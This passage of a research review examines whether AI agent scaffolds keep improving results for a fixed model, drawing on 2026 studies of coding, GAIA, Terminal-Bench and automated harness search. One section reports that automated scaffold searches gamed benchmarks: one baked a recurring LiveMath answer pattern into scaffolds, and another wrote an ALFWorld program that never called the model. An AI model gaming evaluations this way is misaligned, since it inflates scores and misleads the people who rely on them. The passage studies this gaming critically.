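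Human approval handles cases that nobody foresaw, but each decision takes someone's time. The manager agent in the shop refused more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many, making over 900 decisions. A person who spent two minutes on each would have needed about 30 hours, for a business with a quarterly sales target of $15,000. People can reduce this work over time by turning recurring decisions into rules, as harness engineers recommend, but the decisions that remain will tend to be the unusual ones, which take longest.

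When a scaffold supplies judgment the model lacks, the gain may apply only to one setting. A price list for one shop or a checklist for one laboratory can raise a fixed model's score there for years without making it better at the same work elsewhere. The model's ceiling is defined only for general-purpose scaffolds, so it could stay the same while thousands of companies got useful work from the same weights with scaffolds built for their own tasks.

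Expert judgment is especially hard to get in research. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions because each needed specialists who would spend days on the review. If those specialists also had to tell the agent when to keep exploring and which idea to revive, they would be doing much of the work that the agent was meant to take over. A little advice at the right moment might help a lot, such as half an hour on the second day spent explaining that the datasets were too small. The experiment didn't test this because its design ruled out hints about promising approaches.

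Even experts can't reliably check the answers to some questions. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A scaffold that sent every draft to such a committee would have the same error rate and would wait months for each decision.

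## Do scaffold gains shrink as models get stronger?

In Jain's experiment, an improved scaffold made the cheaper model dependable but did not improve the test results of the stronger model, which already passed without it. If this held generally, each new model would need its scaffold less than the one before. Four larger studies each tested several models with the same scaffolds, and their results conflict.

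*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) compares a single agent with teams of agents. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests ten open-weight models in a minimal coding scaffold and in OpenCode, a full coding product. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace, an independent researcher, tested three scaffolds and registered his predictions in advance. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) covers very small models that fit on one consumer graphics card.

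| Study | Scaffolds | Models | Tasks | Gain as models get stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | One agent against four kinds of team | 9 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Six agent benchmarks | Shrinks |
| Hu and colleagues, bug fixing | mini-SWE-agent against OpenCode | 5 Qwen, 5 DeepSeek | 300 from SWE-bench Pro | Shrinks for Qwen; rises, then falls for DeepSeek |
| Hu and colleagues, open-ended work | The same | The same | 70 from ProgramBench, 54 from GitTaskBench | Grows |
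| Starace | A plain loop against two structured scaffolds | 3 from Anthropic, 1 each from Google and OpenAI | 139 GAIA questions | Shrinks on easier questions, but not on harder ones |
| Wang and Huang | Five published scaffolds | 4 with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters | 18 tasks that produce files | Depends on which scaffolds are compared |

### Fixing bugs in existing code

The best evidence for shrinking comes from tasks in which an agent fixes a reported issue in existing code. Hu and colleagues first collected results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet 64.9%. Three richer scaffolds all added more points to the weaker model:

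| Scaffold | Points added, 3.7 Sonnet | Points added, 4 Sonnet | Failures fixed, 3.7 Sonnet | Failures fixed, 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | 29% | 16% |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | 20% | 12% |
| An entry labelled "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 22% | 21% |

Gains in points alone exaggerate the shrinking, so the last two columns give each gain as a share of the tasks the model had failed in mini-SWE-agent. By this measure, OpenHands and SWE-agent still helped the stronger model less, but the third scaffold fixed about the same share of failures for both models. Leaderboard entries can also differ in ways other than the scaffold.

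Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the five Qwen models, to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. They give no uncertainty intervals. As a rough calculation, if the two scaffolds got different results on about 50 of the 300 tasks for each model, chance alone would typically change the difference between the two leads by about ten tasks, as much as the whole fall. However, the lead narrowed gradually across the five models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

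The DeepSeek models showed a different pattern. OpenCode helped the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1, only a little, and helped the mid-strength models more. Its lead with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was only two tasks (34.3% to 33.7%). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex scaffold reliably. In the activity logs, R1 made about 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode and V4-Pro made about 70, which fits this explanation.

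OpenCode had stopped fixing failures even though V4-Pro still failed two thirds of the tasks. One possible reason is that developers have trained recent models on this kind of task, as Hu and colleagues point out. A model trained on bug fixing may no longer need a scaffold to guide it through the usual steps, even if it would still need one for less familiar work.

### Building programs from scratch

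The same ten models and two scaffolds gave the opposite result on open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program and has to write a new codebase, often tens of thousands of lines long, that behaves the same way. In GitTaskBench, it has to work out how to use an existing repository to reach a practical goal. Weaker models gained no more from OpenCode than stronger ones did. On ProgramBench, only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

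Hu and colleagues added scaffold components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones help. They tested them on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, using the strongest model from each family. They call the version with every component NanoHarness.

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
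| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together (NanoHarness) | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The useful subagents had narrow jobs, such as studying how the original program behaves and comparing the new program's output with the original's. General subagents for architecture, coding or testing lowered the scores. So much of the gain came from knowledge of what the task required, which a general-purpose scaffold can't always supply.

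Context compression, which shortens the record of earlier work, cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so some of the loss may have come from stopping sooner. Compression is designed for runs that outgrow the context window, but it can evidently do harm when applied too aggressively.

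For Qwen3.7-Max, the separate gains from the file tools and the specialised subagents sum to 10.5 points, but all the components together added only 7.4. The full set included the harmful components, and two helpful ones may also fix some of the same failures.

NanoHarness helped partly by correcting how much the agent investigated before it started to write. On one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the agent looked only 3 times before starting work in mini-SWE-agent and 45 times in NanoHarness, and its result rose from 62% to 75%. The two models used were among the strongest open-weight models in the study, so model strength alone was not enough to make the agents investigate the right amount.

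### When a team of agents stops paying

Kim, Gu and colleagues make the broadest claim that scaffold gains shrink as models get stronger. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. In the simplest teams, several agents worked independently and the scaffold joined their outputs. In others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated each other, or both. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total step limit, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than a single agent working alone.

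The results varied enormously between tasks. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports these averages, with changes relative to the single agent's score:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |

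Kim, Gu and colleagues concluded from a statistical model fitted to all the results that extra agents tend to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scores above about 45%. In the published version, they report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of validation cases from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They now describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

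The caution is justified because the threshold mixes the strength of the model with the type of task. For the financial questions, agents could search news and company filings in parallel. The Minecraft tasks often needed three steps in a fixed order: look up a recipe, place the materials, and make the object. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see, which would waste budget whether the model was weak or strong.

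*PACE* (2026), another paper on teams of agents, also objects that high and low single-agent scores in existing studies come from different benchmarks. It adds that a team may appear to help weak agents only because it uses more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues limited this problem by matching budgets.

The 94% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because all four kinds of team did slightly worse than the single agent on average on SWE-bench Verified. A rule that always predicted no benefit would probably have done well there too. Each combination on the two coding benchmarks had only 20 tasks, so a single task changed the score by five points.

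The threshold doesn't apply to other kinds of scaffold. OpenCode added almost nothing to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 34% on SWE-bench Pro, while richer scaffolds added four to seven points to Claude 4 Sonnet's 65% on SWE-bench Verified. Kim, Gu and colleagues studied splitting a fixed budget among agents, and excluded gains from extra computation and better tools, which are two of the main reasons scaffolds help.

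A theoretical paper, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), suggests why adding agents may stop helping. In its model, a hierarchy of agents approaches a saturation point, after which more agents or more layers achieve little. To go further, designers have to improve communication between the agents or make their errors less alike. They could do this by changing the design, without a stronger model.

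### The strong model that gained the most

Starace predicted that frontier models would depend less on their scaffolds than weaker models, but found the reverse on harder questions. The study compared three scaffolds. ReAct was a plain loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner proposed steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater decided whether to accept the answer. In the third scaffold, the model wrote a plan and then followed it in a fresh context. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 53 easier GAIA questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times.

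On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as predicted. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all. These figures leave out runs that failed because of a technical fault, and the differences are calculated before rounding:

| Model, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute | Best minus worst | Gap between the two structured scaffolds |
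|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

The growth in scaffold gains within the Anthropic family is even steeper when measured by the share of failures fixed. Moving from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater fixed about 28% of Haiku's failures, 46% of Sonnet's and 63% of Opus's. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffolds affected the models differently, but not in the direction Starace had predicted.

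The scaffolds did not have the same tools. ReAct kept the benchmark software's standard browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points reflect both the tools and the way of working. Starace identifies the comparison between the two structured scaffolds as the clean one because their tools were identical. In that comparison, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which suggests that the gains shrink as models get stronger. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, since it is a frontier model and its gap was 11 points. The comparison also doesn't show what either structure adds to a simple loop, because no simple loop had the same tools.

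The technical fault may also have inflated the 28-point gap. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level had incomplete runs, all of them with Anthropic models. Most of the failures came from an error in fetching web pages that affected only the structured scaffolds. For Opus on Level 2, about a fifth of the runs in each structured scaffold did not finish. Leaving out the runs that hit this error may raise the structured scaffolds' scores, because those runs were probably longer and harder than average. The error occurred when the software had already cut earlier web addresses from the model's context. If every unfinished run counts as wrong, the gap falls to 14 points. The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

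Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but turned reasoning off to control costs. Hu and colleagues and Wang and Huang also ran their models without reasoning. Reasoning can provide some of the same benefit as a scaffold. On AppWorld's hard tasks, for example, more reasoning effort raised coverage as much as the best optimised scaffold did. Frontier models usually reason in ordinary use, so these studies may overstate how much structured scaffolds help there, perhaps more so for models that reason well.

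The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds is also biased upward, because it can never be negative. Even three identical scaffolds would usually show a gap of a few points by chance. No direct comparison between scaffolds showed a clear difference for GPT-5.5, so its 6-point gap may mean very little.

Starace offers two explanations for the results, and the data can't distinguish between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a model's ability when the model is strong and the question is hard, or strong models may have had too little room to improve on the easier questions. Because the tools were unequal, it's also possible that Opus could make better use of a good search tool than Haiku could. That would be a real gain from scaffolding, but it would come from access to the tool rather than from the planner and the rater.

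### When the simple scaffold is too hard for the model

Wang and Huang tested models far weaker than those in the other studies, where a run often ends without producing anything. Their 18 tasks each required the agent to leave certain files on disk, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1. One of the five scaffolds, Mingbird, is their own and is designed for small models. These are the scores with four of the scaffolds on the three models from the Qwen3.5 family:

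| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

As the model grows, Mingbird's lead over pi, another minimal scaffold, shrinks from 0.49 to 0.08, while its lead over mini-SWE-agent grows from 0.65 to 0.82. Both trends come from the same runs and differ only in the baseline scaffold. The small models mostly couldn't produce commands in the format mini-SWE-agent requires, so its scores stayed near zero while the other scaffolds' scores rose. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both earned full marks on eight of the 18 tasks, which left less room for a lead. A fourth model, from another family, adds a peak in the middle. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the scaffold's effect grows or shrinks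 with model size.

A scaffold can thus be a short program and still require a capable model. Mini-SWE-agent works well with frontier models because they already know how to use a command line, which is also why it was a strong baseline in the study by Hu and colleagues. A model with under a billion parameters lacks the command-line skills that the scaffold requires.

The component that helped the smallest model most was a simple rule that stops the agent from repeating the same action. When Wang and Huang removed it, the 0.75-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.41, and eight of the 18 tasks ended without the required file. Mingbird's main feature, a set of checks before the agent may declare its work finished, made no clear difference at any size. Its estimated benefit was about 0.1 for the two smallest models and almost zero for the larger two, but all four estimates could be due to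 chance.

These results need some caution because the winning scaffold belongs to the people who ran the test. The smallest model's score with Mingbird also fell from 0.66 to 0.50 when they repeated the comparison, and to 0.43 in another set of runs with the same settings. Mingbird still beat goose in the repeated comparison.

### Why the gain can rise and then fall

A scaffold helps when a model fails for a reason the scaffold addresses and can make use of the help. It may also break some tasks that the model used to solve. If the model fails a share f of tasks in the simple scaffold, the gain is roughly

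f × a × u − (1 − f) × b,

where a is the share of failures that the scaffold addresses, u is the chance that the model uses the help properly, and b is the share of earlier successes that the scaffold breaks. A stronger model has a lower f but a higher u. In this invented example, a is 50% and b is 5%:

| | Familiar tasks: fails | Uses the help | Gain | Open-ended tasks: fails | Uses the help | Gain |
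|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 90% | 10% | 4 points | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Middling model | 60% | 60% | 16 points | 90% | 10% | 4 points |
| Strong model | 20% | 90% | 5 points | 60% | 60% | 16 points |

The gain is small for models that already succeed and for models that can't use the help, and it peaks in between. On harder tasks, the peak moves towards stronger models. This fits most of the patterns in the studies. On bug fixing, gains rose and then fell across the DeepSeek models, and the Qwen models were already past the peak. On ProgramBench, gains were still rising in both families. On the Minecraft tasks, teams helped little and caused many failures, so their gain was negative. METR detected no benefit from Claude Code or Codex over a decent general scaffold, which would also fit if the frontier models it tested could already do most of what those products help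 with.

This explanation has little predictive value until somebody measures its parts separately, because a curve that can peak anywhere is compatible with a rise, a fall or both. Hu and colleagues' logs give a rough idea of whether a model uses a scaffold's tools, and the simple scaffold's score gives f. The share of failures that a scaffold could address is much harder to measure, and the dispute over scaffolding largely depends on it.

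DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, failed two thirds of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro and gained almost nothing from OpenCode, despite using its tools heavily. Either OpenCode fixed very few of the failures, or it broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed. The remaining failures might need a better model, or they might need a better scaffold than OpenCode. Hu and colleagues tried only one richer scaffold on that benchmark, so their results can't show which.

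Some theoretical work supports the idea that scaffold gains shrink on particular tasks. Wang and Huang cite a result by Gai and colleagues on scaffolds that combine many model calls to compute something that one call can't. The advantage disappears once a larger model, or a longer chain of reasoning, can do the whole job in a single call. This predicts shrinking gains only for tasks that a single call becomes able to handle, so a stronger model may still need the scaffold for larger tasks.

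### What this means for a model that stays fixed

Even if scaffold gains clearly shrank as models got stronger, that would not show that the gains on any one model are leveling off. None of these four studies kept improving one model's scaffold to see when the gains stopped.

The studies are more useful for showing where a fixed model might still gain. For the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models, replacing a minimal scaffold with OpenCode added 2.7 and 0.6 points on bug fixing, but 8.8 and 7.3 on building programs from scratch. An engineer limited to those models would have more reason to work on scaffolds for building programs. But these gains come from existing scaffolds and may be a poor guide to what later ones could add.

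How well a fixed model can use a scaffold's help also depends on the scaffold's design. The smallest model in Wang and Huang's study scored almost nothing in a scaffold that required it to work through a command line, but the same model, with the same weights, scored far more in one designed for small models. If a frontier model frozen today proved too weak for the most complex scaffolds, engineers could try to make those scaffolds easier to use by giving the model fewer choices at each step or clearer tools. That would work only if the model struggled with the scaffold rather than the task itself.

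## Do gains flatten when one model's scaffold keeps being improved?

The direct test of flattening is to keep improving one fixed model's scaffold and score it on held-out tasks. A few studies from 2026 come close to this. One follows the releases of a commercial coding agent, and several let an AI agent rewrite a scaffold over many rounds. They mostly find little lasting improvement on coding tasks for strong models, but large gains on unfamiliar games.

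### Thirty-five releases around one model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba. The study ran 35 successive releases with the same self-hosted copy of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt.

The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, averaging 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. But token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and newer releases called the model 18% more often. Both changes add many tokens because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every call.

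Some of the variation in the success rate is chance, because the two runs of a task gave different results 12.3% of the time. By a rough calculation, this much noise would spread 35 equally good releases over about ten percentage points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others. The noise could also have hidden a steady rise of about four points over the whole series. Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that the rate never returned to its early peak of 39%, but elsewhere they give 39.4% for version 0.4.1, which came later.

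The developers weren't working towards a higher score on these tasks. One release added support for other languages in the interface and rebuilt how the program streams its output. Token use more than doubled with that release, and the share of tasks solved rose from 26% to 33%. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none of them ran the agent on representative coding problems, so a release could make the agent worse without anyone noticing. The flat result is therefore good evidence that ordinary development doesn't automatically make an agent better at fixing bugs. It is much weaker evidence about what engineers could achieve if they measured every change. Releases with more new features did tend to solve more tasks, at a higher cost.

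### Parts that get in each other's way

Adding parts to a scaffold can also undo earlier gains. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran the small model Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of five common parts: an instruction to plan, tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step.

On HotpotQA, the scaffold with only tools scored 0.233 on average over ten repetitions, and the one with all five parts scored 0.177. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five parts, and 43% with tools, reasoning format and reflection.

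In all six pairings of model and benchmark, some smaller set of parts did at least as well as the full set. This is weak evidence that the extra parts do harm, because with many smaller sets and only 100 questions, the best-scoring one would usually match the full set by chance. The ten repetitions on HotpotQA are stronger evidence, and the difference there remains barely significant without the run that first singled out the tools-only scaffold. The harm from extra parts also shrank with stronger models. On HotpotQA, the best set Liu tested beat the full one by 19% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and by almost nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5.

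If the parts of a scaffold interact, a team that adds one at a time and keeps whatever helps can get stuck with a scaffold that no single addition improves, even though a different combination would work better with the same model. The gains then flatten because of how the team searches. Liu argues that this risk is real, because some parts hurt in one combination and help in another. But assuming that each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is present, predicts the small Llama's HotpotQA scores better. If that assumption is right, testing parts one at a time works well enough.

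### How an automated search works

Few human teams rerun a benchmark after every change, but automated scaffold search does this by design. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe the system that Kim and colleagues later used for their comparison of elicitation and expansion. It works as follows:

1. The search starts from a few existing scaffolds and runs the fixed model in each of them on a collection of tasks, the search set.
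2. It saves each scaffold's code, its scores and the complete logs of its runs in a folder.
3. A coding agent, called the proposer, looks through the folders, works out why attempts failed, and writes one or more new scaffolds.
4. The search checks that each new scaffold runs, scores it on the search set, and saves the results in a new folder.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Only then do the researchers score the best scaffolds on held-out tasks, if they have any.

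A typical run tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and took a few hours. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, proposed the scaffolds, and the fixed model varied across runs. On text classification, the best scaffold reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read the logs, and 41.3% when it could read only code and scores.

| Tasks | Fixed model | Best existing scaffold | Scaffold from the search | Held-out tasks? |
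|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classification datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 48.6% | Yes |
| Nine other classification datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.2% | 73.1% | Yes |
| Olympiad-level mathematics | Average of five | 38.1% | 38.8% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% | No |

The mathematics scaffold retrieves solved problems for the model to read, and it beats the best simple retrieval method by less than a point. Without any retrieval, the models averaged 34.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its published code. Their own search started from Terminus-KIRA, which scores 74.7% on the leaderboard, and improved on that by 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, or between one and two of the 89 tasks.

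Lee and colleagues describe how two searches progressed, and the gains arrived very differently in each. On classification, the search matched the final results of two rival search methods after only four evaluations. It kept improving and finished more than ten points ahead of them.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the search's scores fell before they improved. The starting scaffold scored 64.4% in the search's own runs. The first two rounds scored 58.9% and 57.8% because new cleanup instructions made the agent delete files it still needed. The proposer identified the problem in round three and dropped the instructions, but that version and the next three also scored below the starting scaffold. Round seven produced the best version of the ten-round run by keeping the existing logic and adding one step before the first model call. This step lists the machine's files, programming languages and installed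 software, which saves the agent a few turns of exploration. Anyone who had stopped after round six would have concluded that the scaffold could not be improved further.

### Why a best-so-far curve flattens anyway

Charts of these searches usually plot the best score found so far. That line can't fall, and luck will push it up even if the scaffolds don't improve. Suppose a search tries 40 equally good scaffolds, each of which solves half of 100 tasks on average. The best of the first 10 will score about 58%, and the best of all 40 about 61%. The chart will show fast gains followed by slow ones, which is the shape people expect from flattening.

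Scoring the winner on held-out tasks removes this kind of luck. In the example, its score would drop back to about 50%. Lee and colleagues used held-out tasks for classification and mathematics. For Terminal-Bench 2, they searched and scored on the same tasks, because splitting such a small benchmark would have left too few tasks for the search. They also checked the winning scaffolds for code that named particular tasks.

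### What the gains consist of

A scaffold can also raise its score by exploiting quirks of the benchmark or by using more computation. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, devised a way to separate these from real improvement. They compare four scores. S(H₀) and S(H₁) are the scores of the simple scaffold and of the one the search produced. S(H₀⁺) is the score of the simple scaffold when it may use as much computation as H₁, for instance through repeated attempts. S(H₁⁻) is the score of H₁ after the removal of any tricks that work only on that benchmark. The total gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀), then splits into three parts:

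- Overfitting: S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)
- Extra computation: S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)
- The remainder: S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

An AI agent looks for the tricks and a person reviews its findings. Any trick they miss is counted in the remainder, so the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 settings, which combined 11 models, four benchmarks and three search methods. In 21 of them, the search produced a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, 54% of the gain was overfitting and 14% was extra computation, which leaves at most 32% for real improvement. In 14 of the 21 settings, overfitting and extra computation together made up more than half of the gain.

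These averages hide very large differences between benchmarks. Grouping the 21 settings gives this (figures rounded):

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
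| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure mostly reflects two benchmarks that were easy to exploit. In LiveMath, some questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern and built it into the scaffold, one as program code, one as a default rule and one as an instruction in the prompt.

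Held-out tasks did not expose this trick, because the same option was right in all 53 held-out questions that contained it. With its new scaffold, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. A score on held-out tasks rules out luck, but not a quirk shared by the whole benchmark.

On CREATE, the searches mostly produced scaffolds that get more answers by making more model calls. One scaffold made 20 calls per question. For one model, the simple scaffold did better than the new one when given the same computation.

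The SWE-bench gains look more like engineering. One scaffold, for example, warned the model when an edit command had changed nothing. Qwen3-4B gained 27 points and Qwen3-30B gained 33 on the 48 search tasks, and both also improved on held-out tasks. Two stronger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, gained 8 and 13 points, but all of that gain was in the remainder, and both did worse on held-out tasks than with the simple scaffold. The 90% in the table therefore considerably overstates the real improvement.

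Claude Opus 4.8's three settings come closest to a world where models have stopped improving, because Opus 4.8 was also the proposer and no stronger model supplied the ideas. It gained 49 points on LiveMath, all from the trick, and about three quarters of its gain on CREATE came from extra computation. It gained nothing on SWE-bench. That may be partly because it had little room to improve, since Ding and colleagues used only tasks that can be resolved within an hour, and Opus 4.8 may already have solved most of them.

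### A perfect score without the model

The most extreme result came from ALFWorld, where an agent has to find objects in a simulated home and do things such as heat them or put them away. The fixed model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved none of the 50 search tasks in the simple scaffold. A search with Opus 4.8 as proposer expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, and the new version solved all 50 without ever calling Qwen.

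The 503 lines are an ordinary program with a table of where 47 kinds of objects are usually found, rules such as using the fridge to cool something, and code that recognises the fixed wording of the task descriptions. The program also solved 93.3% of the held-out tasks, which included types of chores and a room that did not appear in the search.

The fixed model's weights contributed nothing to this scaffold's score, which would have been the same with any model or none, so the result doesn't show that scaffolding removed the model's ceiling. The knowledge came from the proposer, Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8 already had information about this well-known benchmark from its training, which would explain why the program could handle chores outside the search set. A weak model's score can therefore rise because a stronger model has written the answers into the scaffold,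 and gains from that source would stop once the fixed model was as strong as the proposer.

For this reason, a ceiling has to refer to general-purpose scaffolds, but the line between general and specific is hard to draw. For a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, a different search method produced written advice, such as where to look for food first and which appliance heats things, instead of a program. The model still chose every action. Ding and colleagues counted 44% of the resulting gain as overfitting, though some of the advice would be sensible in any kitchen.

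A company with a fixed routine might be very happy with the 503-line program, because it costs almost nothing to run. People who expect scaffolding to keep producing gains for years could fairly count such programs among those gains. But the program would probably break if someone reworded the tasks, and no one could tell that from an ALFWorld score.

### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

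A search uses many attempts at the tasks, which an engineer could instead use to solve the tasks directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these two uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave every method five attempts per task. All methods started from a scaffold that provided only command-line access, and each model proposed the changes to its own scaffold.

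They ran each method without the benchmark's tests, so that the model had to judge its own work, and again with them. These are the averages over the three models, in percent:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the bare scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling: five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement: each attempt builds on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
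| Search for one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the models scored slightly lower after five rounds of search than with no search. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Letting the model choose among five ordinary attempts worked better.

With tests, the search trails parallel sampling by three points when both methods may count any success in five attempts. The gap between 82.0% and 69.7% is larger because it compares parallel sampling's best of five attempts with the search's success rate on single attempts. Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick that best attempt, which is why its two figures are identical. Since the search trails even when both methods get five attempts, its new scaffolds added no gain beyond that of plain repetition.

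A good scaffold could still be the better choice, because a team can search for it once and reuse it on new tasks, including tasks without tests. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, choosing the best scaffold on another 10, and evaluating it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks, 1.2 points is less than half a task, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

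They also doubled the budget for Opus 4.6, which gives the most direct measurement of flattening in any of these studies:

| Opus 4.6 | Budget of 5 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for one scaffold, without tests | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Search for one scaffold, with tests, pass@1 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Search for one scaffold, held-out tasks | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Parallel sampling, with tests | 84.8% | 88.7% |
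| Scaffold rewritten for each task, with tests, any success | 89.9% | 94.4% |

The extra rounds of search added about half a point on the tasks used for the search and nothing on the held-out tasks. But the first five rounds had added only one to three points, so the gains were small even before they flattened. When the tests could be used to pick out successful attempts, making more attempts kept helping, whether or not the scaffold changed.

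Wang and colleagues read the changes and found most of them sensible but narrow. One added a note on which software version to install for a particular task, and another on how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. Such notes save time on tasks the agent could already solve, but the hardest tasks stayed unsolved, much as Kim and colleagues found with hard HotpotQA questions. The notes also made the prompts longer, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

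They suggest that Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the scaffold, because a command line is enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. But on the previous version of the benchmark, leaderboard figures collected by Lee and colleagues show large differences between scaffolds. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode. If these figures are sound, human engineers found large gains that a few rounds of automated search missed. However, several teams have tuned their scaffolds to that version's 89 tasks, so part of the 24-point range may also be overfitting.

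### Unfamiliar games

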